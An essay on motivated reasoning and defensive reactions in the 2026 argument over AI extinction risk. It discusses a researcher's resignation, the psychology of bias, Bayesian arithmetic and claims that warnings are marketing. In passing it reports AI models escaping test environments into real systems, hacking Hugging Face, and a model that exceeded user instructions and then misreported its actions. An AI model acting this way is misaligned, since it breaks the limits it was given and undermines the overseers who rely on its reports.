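# Defensive reactions to AI risk and motivated reasoning in debates about new technologies

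## Motivated reasoning and the argument over AI risk

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that is biased, usually without the person noticing, toward a conclusion they want to reach. Psychologists have studied it in arguments about capital punishment, gun control, veganism, climate change and nanotechnology (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*). People on both sides of the argument over AI risk also often accuse each other of it, especially when discussing existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. People who warn of that risk suspect that those who dismiss it cannot bear to think about it, while their opponents suspect them of enjoying the drama or selling something.

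### The dispute of September 2026

Both suspicions appeared in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on the social platform X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with everyone's lives by racing toward superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

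Coxon argued that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it a sham (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

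Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported these statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. They called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does.

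Coxon and Hubinger can reliably tell us that people at these companies believe AI could kill everyone. Whether it really could is a separate question, and their answers to it are forecasts. The forecasts have different deadlines, since "the end of the decade" means 2030 and Hubinger's ten years end in 2036.

The warning alarmed some readers. It followed disclosures over the summer by both OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) treated both the incidents and the resignation as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation. Others, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, took the warning for marketing. It was odd marketing in at least one respect,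 because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the episode threatened to complicate the sale, as The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* noted.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" and attributed the reaction to AI to fear of data centres and fear of change, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. He also argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms, which is a claim about AI rather than about people's fears. Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, so critics could dismiss his explanation as motivated too.

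### What motivated reasoning is

Researchers still quote the definition in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguishes two kinds. An accuracy motive is the wish to be right, whatever the answer, and a directional motive is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. People who want to be right use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it. On its own, "motivated reasoning" now nearly always refers to cases where a directional motive outweighs the wish to be right.

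An experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock is a good example of how an accuracy motive affects judgement. Subjects judged guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who expected to have to justify their judgement to other people relied less on the evidence they saw first. Telling subjects they would have to justify themselves made no difference if they had already read the evidence, which suggests that the motive changed how they read it and not merely how cautiously they answered.

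As evidence for directional motives, Kunda cites two studies about health. In one, experimenters led some people to believe that toothbrushing was bad for them and others that it was good. Those told it was bad recalled having brushed less often in recent weeks. A study of caffeine found the same pattern. The natural reading is that people wanted to believe their own habits were healthy and searched their memories accordingly. Kunda points out that they may instead have changed their opinion of toothbrushing without noticing and then inferred their past behaviour from the new opinion, without any wish to see their habits as healthy. She thinks this explanation is plausible for the toothbrushing study, where the researchers tried hard to hide the change of opinion from their subjects, and less plausible for the caffeine study, where they did not.

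Popular versions of Kunda's account tend to omit its limit on motivated reasoning. People can draw the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. In experiments, people's beliefs shifted toward what they wanted to believe, but the facts limited the shift. When experimenters told introverts and extraverts that extraversion leads to success, both groups came to see themselves as somewhat more extraverted than when they heard the same about introversion, but the extraverts still rated themselves far above the introverts. In a famous 1959 experiment, people whom researchers had induced to describe a dull task as very enjoyable later rated it only 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5.

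Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the resulting state of mind. People do look for evidence and weigh it, but they don't realize that their search was one-sided, or that they would have found different evidence if they had wanted a different conclusion.

Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is ambiguous and easy to bend, and they suspect that it grows stronger the closer a question comes to a person's sense of who they are. In their example, a coffee drinker hears that coffee is unhealthy. The news may spoil the next cup, but it may also hurt because drinking coffee is part of how that person lives and thinks of themselves. Forecasts of AI risk are very open to interpretation because they concern an event that has never happened, caused by machines that nobody has yet built. Many people have also built their careers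 around AI or around warning of it, so the question may bear on their sense of who they are.

Confirmation bias, lying and simple error can also produce bad beliefs or statements. Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes when seeking, judging or recalling evidence, whatever the cause. A teacher who decided in 2023 that chatbots cannot do mathematics, and who remembers their blunders but forgets their successes, shows confirmation bias even if she would be delighted to be wrong. A liar may reason well but misreport the conclusion, as when an executive who privately thinks the danger is negligible tells reporters it is grave so that the product will sound powerful. People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with what they wish were true. Suppose a reader misremembers Hubinger's figure of 10% a decade as 10% a year. The chance of surviving ten such years is 0.9 to the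 tenth power, or about 35%, so the reader believes that humanity has a 65% chance of dying out by 2036. Rereading the post would correct the mistake.

The difference between lying and motivated reasoning matters in the Coxon affair because so much of the quarrel was about sincerity. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the forecast is wrong, but Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sees good reason to believe that at least some of the companies mean what they say. If so, those companies are not lying, but they might still be engaged in motivated reasoning, since people who do that are sincere too. The same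 is true of a sceptic who sincerely finds the whole idea silly.

### Priors and Bayes factors

People can also disagree, sincerely and for good, with no motive at work on either side. A little arithmetic shows how. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. A Bayes factor is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim. To find it, ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and divide by how likely it would be if the claim were false:

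odds after = odds before × Bayes factor

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century (odds of 1 to 99), and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance (1 to 4). Researchers inside the leading AI companies then issue a public warning. Ana and Ben agree that such a warning had a 60% chance of appearing if AI will cause extinction this century and a 20% chance if it won't, so the Bayes factor is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying their odds by 3 brings Ana to 3 to 99, or about 3%, and Ben to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

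Ana and Ben read the same warning and gave it the same weight, but the gap between them grew from 19 to 40 percentage points, even though neither made a mistake. It now looks to Ben as if Ana is ignoring a serious warning, and to Ana as if Ben has panicked.

They could also disagree about the factor itself. Anyone who thinks that AI researchers would issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real should set it at 1, and then the warning changes nothing. People who call the warnings marketing are making this claim about the evidence, which may be right or wrong. But the arithmetic rules out choosing the factor by looking at the answer it gives. On Ana and Ben's figures, the researchers would have had a 40% chance of staying silent if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, a factor of one half. So a person who would have been reassured by silence has to be somewhat alarmed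 by the warning.

People do hold priors this far apart. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Because the respondents are specialists, the survey is weak evidence of what the general public believes. Its question is also broader than Hubinger's claim, since it includes outcomes that people survive. Still, it is hard to dismiss the belief as fringe when over half of such a group puts the risk at 10% or more, though the rest put it lower.

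### Defensive reactions

Many responses to talk of AI risk nonetheless seem to come from something other than a low prior. A defensive reaction to a claim serves to ward off a threat to the hearer's comfort, interests or identity rather than to assess the claim. The five usually listed are avoiding the subject, ridiculing it, changing it, attacking the speaker, and demanding proof that nobody could supply. The September dispute has examples that at least outwardly fit most of these, but a fair-minded person might also do any of the five.

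Avoidance is the hardest reaction to observe because it consists of articles people do not read and conversations they do not have. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred information that agreed with them, though the size of the effect varied considerably between studies. But a person may also avoid the subject because they are busy with their children and have no say in what OpenAI does.

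Ridicule is common on both sides of the argument over AI risk. Marcus's subtitle refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", while Futrelle mocks the other side as "deniers". Yet Marcus also argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every last human, and he has not seen it done well. An article can contain both mockery and a real objection, and the mockery is poor evidence about where the objection came from.

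Changing the subject is also open to more than one explanation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. That could be a way to avoid thinking about extinction, but it is also what someone should say if they think extinction is very unlikely and public attention is scarce.

Critics quickly attacked Coxon himself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, notes that he reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or at most a few months. Marcus, who does not side with Coxon on the main question, objects to lies about how long Coxon worked there and to a thread that portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Spreading falsehoods about a witness is indefensible, but when a claim rests on what the witness saw, it is defensible to ask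 how long he was there and what he stands to gain, because both bear directly on the Bayes factor.

Nobody can prove in advance that AI will cause human extinction, so no evidence that could arrive in time to matter will persuade a person who demands that proof. An author could meet Marcus's demand, however, by writing a better account. Frustrated advocates tend to mistake reasonable requests like this for impossible ones.

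None of these reactions proves a motive by itself, and researchers have argued since before Kunda wrote over whether anything else could. Intelligence and training don't make people immune to motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, who studies how people judge risks, points out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists sometimes fall for it. He finds this humbling, though not for people who detect motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

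That leaves three explanations for the disagreement over AI risk. The first is that people dismiss the risk because doing so protects them from fear, a threat to their livelihood or a break with their own group. The second is that the people who warn about the risk are the ones engaged in motivated reasoning, because they gain money, importance or a sense of purpose from believing their warnings. The third is that most people on both sides reason about as well as people usually do, but start from different premises about what AI is and what it can become.

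## The case that people dismiss AI risk to protect themselves

People who explain dismissal of AI risk as self-protection usually start from conversations in which they mention possible extinction and the other person laughs or changes the subject before hearing any argument for it. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, calls the usual first response "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief" in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. Others who worry about AI make the same complaint. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk on podcasts, six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety, though one attributed the warnings themselves to status anxiety.

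The strongest version of the argument is that believing in AI risk has immediate drawbacks, while dismissing it has none. Believing that AI might kill everyone is unpleasant for nearly anyone and could cost some people their income. A parent has to picture her children not growing up, and an engineer has to ask whether he should resign. The evidence is also ambiguous enough that anyone who wants to disbelieve can find a respectable reason.

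PauseAI lists ordinary beliefs that the idea of extinction threatens: that people can easily control technology, that someone clever is in charge, and that "I will probably grow old, and so will my children". A person who holds these beliefs and hears scientists contradict them needs to explain why the scientists talk that way. PauseAI thinks two common explanations, that companies are hyping their products and that the worriers belong to a cult, appeal to people mainly because they are comforting.

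PauseAI assumes that the danger is real. But a wish to disbelieve would lead people to reject a false warning just as it would a true one, so even if PauseAI is entirely right about the psychology, that is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

It is also doubtful that most people dismiss the risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. PauseAI's account dates from around 2023 and may have fitted the public better then. PauseAI could reply that people who say this to a pollster and then go back to their chatbots are compartmentalising, or setting the belief aside so that it doesn't disturb them. But someone with no influence over AI companies can believe in the danger and still sensibly go to work. Self-protection is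 more useful for explaining why some people do dismiss the risk, and especially why some of them do it so quickly.

### Thoughts that people drop before examining them

Motivated reasoning, as Kunda describes it, seems too slow to explain an instant reaction. People need time to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and a person who laughs immediately has not built one. Research on how brains learn from reward may explain such reactions.

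Animals repeat actions that led to something good and drop actions that led to something bad, and the brain's dopamine system helps drive this learning. Attending to a thought is also a kind of action, because there is always something else to think about. With experience, the start of a line of thought comes to predict how the rest will feel. If the first few words of an argument predict discomfort, the person's attention moves elsewhere, and the relief makes the same shift more likely next time. Because they never consciously consider the argument, they don't feel that they have ignored anything and only notice that the subject seems silly or dull.

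An engineer at an AI company might take a warning seriously, quarrel with a colleague about it and sleep badly, then months later scroll past a headline about superintelligence. If a friend asks why, he says it was hype. He believes this, but he thought of the reason only after he had scrolled past. The discomfort he avoids may be fear of death, but it can also be the prospect of admitting a mistake or rethinking many other opinions, so the account covers even people who never feel frightened. A small bias of this kind at each step of a long argument could add up to a large one, though how large is guesswork.

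All this is an extrapolation from research on reward, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI risk. Quick rejection can also come from knowledge, as when a physicist who doesn't feel threatened deletes an email about a perpetual motion machine without finishing it. It can come from ignorance too, since people form instant opinions of technologies they have barely heard of, such as nanotechnology.

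A fair test would use claims that are equally far-fetched but not equally unpleasant, such as that AI will cure ageing by 2036 and that it will kill everyone by then. Someone who distrusts wild forecasts should reject both about equally fast, but someone who is avoiding discomfort should reject the forecast of death much faster.

### Avoiding a frightening thought

The most familiar version of this view is that people dismiss AI risk because they can't bear the fear. PauseAI compares this to "normalcy bias", the tendency in a disaster to assume that life will go on as usual, and reports that about 80% of people show signs of it. Survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and around 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. But many people in the towers can't have known how serious the danger was,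 so the delay may reflect confusion more than a wish to believe that all was well.

Health research has better evidence. In *Does psychosocial stress exacerbate avoidant responses to cancer information*, a survey of older adults in England, 13% of people with no fear of cancer avoided at least one kind of information about it, compared with 24% of those with moderate fear and 35% of those with high fear. A survey can't establish that the fear came first, since avoiding information might also keep people frightened. Even in the most fearful group, about two thirds avoided none of this information.

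These findings are also limited as evidence about AI risk, because people who dismiss that risk deny that the danger exists. Someone who skips a leaflet about cancer still believes in cancer, and is probably more convinced of the danger than most. The cancer figures are no evidence that avoiding information about a danger leads people to deny it.

People may also avoid information because of what they would then have to do, rather than because it frightens them. *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* describes a laboratory experiment that can separate these motives. Researchers showed participants an infographic about prediabetes, then offered to let them calculate their own risk. Beforehand, they randomly told some participants that if their risk was high, a physician from the campus health centre would contact them to schedule blood tests. They told the rest only to expect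 information about what to do next. The possible bad news was the same for everyone, so if those expecting the physician's call refused more often, the obligation must have put them off.

The same design would work for AI. Researchers could offer engineers a short briefing on extinction risk and tell half of them that the organisers would ask anyone the briefing convinced to sign a public statement. If engineers in that half turned down the briefing more often, they would be avoiding the obligation to sign. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

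The nearest evidence on comforting beliefs about AI concerns something much milder than AI risk, the use of chatbots to write messages. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants expected people they knew well to do this far less than Americans in general. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that people want to think well of those close to them, but the participants might also have known something about their friends' habits.

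Something other than self-protection may explain the lack of alarm about AI. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it because the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind. AI is more likely to make people think of a helpful program on a phone. People judge risks partly by how they feel, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. A remote, abstract danger produces little feeling even when the stated probability is high.

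If Wiggins is right, many people are calm because nothing has frightened them, not because they have pushed the fear away. A vivid, believable description of how an AI catastrophe might unfold should make people more worried if they had merely never pictured one, but more dismissive if they are protecting themselves.

### Protecting an income or a life's work

If the danger is real, AI researchers may have to give up a salary, or the belief that decades of their work did good, as well as their peace of mind. The best anecdote to support the view that people dismiss AI risk to protect themselves comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who took years to accept warnings that he now repeats. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, Bengio said that pride makes it hard for researchers to accept that decades of their own work could threaten everyone. He said that he "didn't want to think too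 much about it", and guessed that the same was true of others.

Bengio was admitting his own fault, which makes his account more credible than the same charge from an opponent. But he was recalling his old opinion after changing his mind, and people who do that often see their old opinion as a bias. His account also shows that evidence can eventually persuade someone who has such a motive.

According to research reviewed in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), business managers who start out optimistic about a new product tend to interpret later bad news charitably and persist with products that are failing. The review attributes this to sunk investments and office politics rather than a lack of expertise, and concludes that better data won't help while those incentives last. Managers do eventually see the sales figures, whereas an AI developer who is wrong about extinction won't be corrected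 in time to act on it.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether AI developers dismiss risk to protect themselves, by threatening their income or pride and measuring whether their estimate of the risk fell. The only evidence about developers is anecdotal, and not all of it supports the claim. Samuel Marks says that concern at Anthropic tends to rise with seniority, and the senior employees presumably have the most money and pride at stake.

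There is more research on people whose jobs AI might take. Their motive would be a little different. A programmer or an illustrator has no reason to insist that AI is safe to build, but has a strong reason to hope it is not very capable. A person who believes AI will never do her job will also find it hard to believe that AI could overpower humanity. If threatened workers protect themselves this way, those whose jobs are most exposed to AI should be the least worried about being replaced.

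Surveys mostly suggest that people whose jobs are threatened by AI worry about the risk rather than dismiss it. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, against 29% of manual and service workers, although earlier waves of automation mainly threatened routine manual jobs. Most of the students interviewed for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) felt some stress about AI taking jobs. Only two were fairly optimistic about their own prospects. One reasoned that AI makes too many mistakes to be a serious competitor, which may be a comforting belief or the student's honest assessment.

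Programmers in an older survey were less worried, with only 24.2% seeing AI code generators as more than a trivial threat, according to *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025). Those who trusted the tools more were also more afraid of losing their jobs. The simplest explanation is that people don't fear losing their jobs to a tool they think is bad. Self-protection would also explain the pattern if frightened programmers talked themselves into distrusting the tools and so stopped being afraid.

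*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a poll of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. This hostility doesn't show that artists deny what AI can do, since a person can refuse to use a technology because they think it is powerful.

The closest thing to an experiment on threatened workers is *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), in which writers compared passages by people with passages by AI and learned afterwards that they had preferred some of the AI passages. Several said this hurt their sense of themselves as experts. One distinguished writing for money from writing as a way of thinking, which might have been a defensive response. But another concluded that AI is "a lot more threatening than people anticipate", so for at least one writer, hurt professional pride led to more concern about AI. Their comments were about writing, which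 is a very different subject from extinction.

### Fear of looking foolish

Talking about extinction can also damage a person's reputation. PauseAI notes that people laughed when the subject first came up at a White House press event, and quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Clune was worried but hid it, so his account is evidence that researchers concealed their beliefs, but not that fear of ridicule changed them.

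Concealment can still mislead other people. Suppose five members of a laboratory each privately put the risk at 10%, but keep quiet because the others seem unconcerned. Each then sees four calm colleagues who know the field well, and may sensibly lower their own estimate. If they all do, they have drawn a fair inference from misleading evidence rather than reasoned toward a conclusion they wanted, but to an outsider they would look the same as five people in denial.

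Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would show how much people understate AI risk for fear of ridicule. If they do, they should give higher estimates when nobody can trace the answers to them. The pressure may also have changed direction since Clune's experience. In a poll, over half of Americans said that AI may well destroy humanity, so people who dismiss the risk probably now look foolish in some groups.

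### Dislike of the people who warn

Some people find it hard to agree with someone they dislike. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, writes that Coxon has been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Hamiel also promises to answer Coxon's statements directly, so the insult doesn't replace an argument. But a reader who already finds AI researchers ridiculous may not read past the insult.

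An experiment on sorting geometric shapes, reported in *Epistemic spillovers*, gives reason to take this idea seriously. Participants could learn both how well other people sorted the shapes and what those people thought about politics. They preferred to hear from people who shared their politics, even when others were better at the task. They were also more influenced by like-minded people and overestimated how well those people sorted the shapes. This overestimate seemed to explain why participants consulted them. Politics has no bearing on sorting shapes, so the preference is hard to defend as a reasonable judgement about whom to trust.

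The same thing could happen when someone connects AI warnings with a political camp or a kind of person they dislike. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same warning attributed to different speakers. Readers can reasonably trust a warning less because the speaker has been wrong before or has something to sell, but trusting it less merely because the speaker votes for the other party would be hard to justify. The same effect would also lead people who fear AI to overrate one another.

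### Disliking the remedy

The experiments closest to the argument over AI concern what people think a warning will lead to. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people are more likely to deny a problem when they dislike the usual remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then considered a policy response. Some read about a carbon tax or other regulation, which Republicans generally oppose, while others read about free-market remedies such as green technology.

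Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reported that people may deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell, a co-author, said that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." In one experiment, participants read the same statement about rising temperatures, paired with one of two policies. When the policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats. But in an experiment on crime, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

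The gap of 33 percentage points is large, but each experiment had just 120 to 188 participants, only some of whom were Republicans. Motivated reasoning also may not explain the whole gap, because a Republican who sees a carbon tax may conclude that a political opponent wrote the whole text and trust its figures less for that reason.

Later work supports the general idea. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four experiments on issues that did not initially divide conservatives and liberals. Once the researchers paired an issue with a conservative or liberal remedy, the two groups came to disagree about how serious it was. Some people played down the problem because they disliked the remedy, and others exaggerated it because they liked the remedy. Both could happen with AI. For example, a person who has long wanted to rein in technology companies has a reason to welcome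 news that their products are dangerous.

A much larger study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them worked, but they shifted attitudes by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and by about as much in one party as in the other. Campbell and Kay both took part in that research. It wasn't designed to repeat their experiment on regulation and the free market, but its results make an effect of 33 points look unusually large.

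To see how solution aversion would apply to AI, suppose Carla runs a small company that sells a chatbot. She hears "AI is dangerous" and takes it to mean "AI must be stopped". Her company would then close and thirty people would lose their jobs. That would be terrible, so she decides that AI can't be all that dangerous. The last step is a mistake, because a conclusion can be terrible for her and still be true.

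Carla could instead have opposed a halt without lowering her estimate of the risk. She might think that a halt would fail because other countries would carry on, or that compulsory safety tests would achieve more at a lower cost. If solution aversion is affecting her estimate, it will be lower after a warning that ends with a call for a halt than after the same warning with a call for publicly funded safety research. Researchers could easily test this with a few hundred people like Carla, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

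In September 2026 the public heard Coxon's warning and Senator Sanders's proposal for a pause almost together. Emil Michael's preference for free-market remedies looks like solution aversion, but he may have first judged the danger small and then chosen a mild remedy to match. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) faced the same difficulty in studying climate policy. They found that belief in climate change was linked to greater support for policies against it, especially among Republicans, but opposition to the policies may have caused the disbelief.

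Reactance, a related idea, is resistance to being told what to do. Unlike solution aversion, which comes from disliking the proposed action, reactance can occur even when a person has no objection to the action. An engineer who was already thinking of leaving an AI company may become determined to stay when a stranger online says he must leave, and may also start defending the company's safety record.

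*Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who take public positions, comes close to testing for reactance. Participants read a newspaper article by a scientist about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger, another added a call for laws to warn the public, and a third called for laws to regulate and mandate solutions. Comparing the versions shows whether a demand changes how credible readers find the scientist. To isolate reactance, though, an experiment would have to keep the remedy the same and change only the wording, from "you could" to "you must". No such experiment on AI risk seems to exist, so the reactance explanation is still mostly a guess based on how people behave in arguments.

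### Low estimates that people reach calmly

The main objection is that a person can think the risk is low without being afraid of anything. Ana did nothing wrong by starting at 1%. She might have done so because people have predicted the end of the world many times and always been wrong, as PauseAI itself concedes. She might also think that an AI system would need factories, electricity and human help for longer than the warnings assume. Answering these reasons requires showing that they are mistaken.

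Gary Marcus scornfully dismisses the idea of extinction by 2030, but he also sorts Coxon's claims into those that are true, those that are speculative and those outside Coxon's expertise. He accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. A person who only wanted to feel safe would have little reason to accept so many unpleasant claims.

PauseAI's account is hard to test on people like these because almost any response can count as evidence for it. If Ana laughs, PauseAI can call it denial, and if she gives an argument, PauseAI can call it rationalising. The account becomes useful only when it predicts something that a calm sceptic would not do, such as lowering her estimate of the risk on hearing that someone wants a ban. More careful versions accept that there are rational arguments for a low estimate and claim only that motives make those arguments easier to accept.

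Some people may dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps nobody had explained the ideas to them, or they had avoided the subject because it was unpleasant or seemed a waste of time. Offering them a good explanation would help to distinguish these cases. People who had never heard the arguments should sometimes change their minds, while people who are protecting themselves should tend to refuse the explanation or hunt for faults in it. A calm sceptic might also listen to all of it, ask sensible questions and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%.

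## The case that warnings about AI are themselves motivated

People who warn about AI can also have reasons to want their beliefs to be true. Critics accuse AI companies of calling their products dangerous to sell them, and safety researchers of belonging to a community that rewards alarm. Some philosophers think artists, writers and academics accept bad arguments against AI because AI threatens their work. These accusations concern different people, so one could be right even if the others are wrong.

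### Danger as advertising

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies worth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Customers who believe AI could end civilisation will easily believe it can handle emails. Serazio thinks the danger may be real and doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, but he thinks talking about the danger helps to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends it to.

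The idea that warnings about AI serve as marketing was already common in 2023, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* summarized it as "The paranoia is the marketing." The Irish Times (2024) offered Facebook as a precedent. Facebook's share price fell in 2018 after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested users' data, supposedly to sway elections. The price recovered within a year, and the company's market value later doubled. The newspaper suggested that the scandal made Facebook sound impressive, although there is little evidence that the data swayed voters. But Facebook might have recovered just as quickly for other reasons, such as continued strong advertising sales.

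In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames warnings about AI on the industry's myth that exceptionally clever men build machines nobody else can understand. He thinks the companies have promoted this myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it. He is therefore accusing them of motivated reasoning rather than lying.

Investors are a more plausible audience for such advertising than the public. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), some reasoned that if AI is very dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Others feared that the talk of doom could backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) likewise said that frightening talk looked like a bad pitch to consumers but could win over investors and large business customers.

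Other critics think the companies are trying to influence regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would sideline its competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that the companies want to escape regulation by making present harms look small beside future ones. A company could want both, seeking rules that hurt small rivals while avoiding rules that would hurt its own products. But critics should specify which rules they mean, because otherwise the accusation fits whatever the company does.

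### What a sales motive predicts

If companies warn about AI to make sales, the warnings should get stronger when the companies most need money. They should also emphasize the product's power rather than its faults, require little sacrifice from the companies, and come mainly from people with something to sell.

AI executives softened their warnings about job losses in 2026, as public hostility grew and shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares, Axios reported in *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of a white-collar bloodbath but now said that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. OpenAI's policy chief had already asked industry leaders in April to tone down their rhetoric, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*.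 Gizmodo, relying on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, wrote that Anthropic's prospectus would list public fear and anger as a key risk to the business. The companies do seem to adjust what they say to suit their finances, as the critics suspect, but in this case they had a financial reason to reassure people rather than alarm them.

Companies in other industries have nearly always played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril describes how American cigarette companies agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, and says that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. He concludes that AI executives have found a radically new strategy. The same history could also suggest that advertising danger is bad for business and that the executives talk about extinction because they believe in it. However, the abilities that might make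 AI dangerous are largely the ones customers pay for, which isn't true of a reactor's potential to explode.

OpenAI has made some sacrifices that a pure sales motive doesn't easily explain. Fortune (2026) reported that the company stopped training new models for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work over safety concerns, while Anthropic was insisting that it had no need to slow down. Both were preparing to sell shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so OpenAI risked falling behind its main rival. But the sacrifice was small. OpenAI launched the delayed model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence,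 means AI that can do most things as well as a person.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers raised concerns during testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The tests found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). These findings are poor advertising, because few customers want an assistant that behaves this way.

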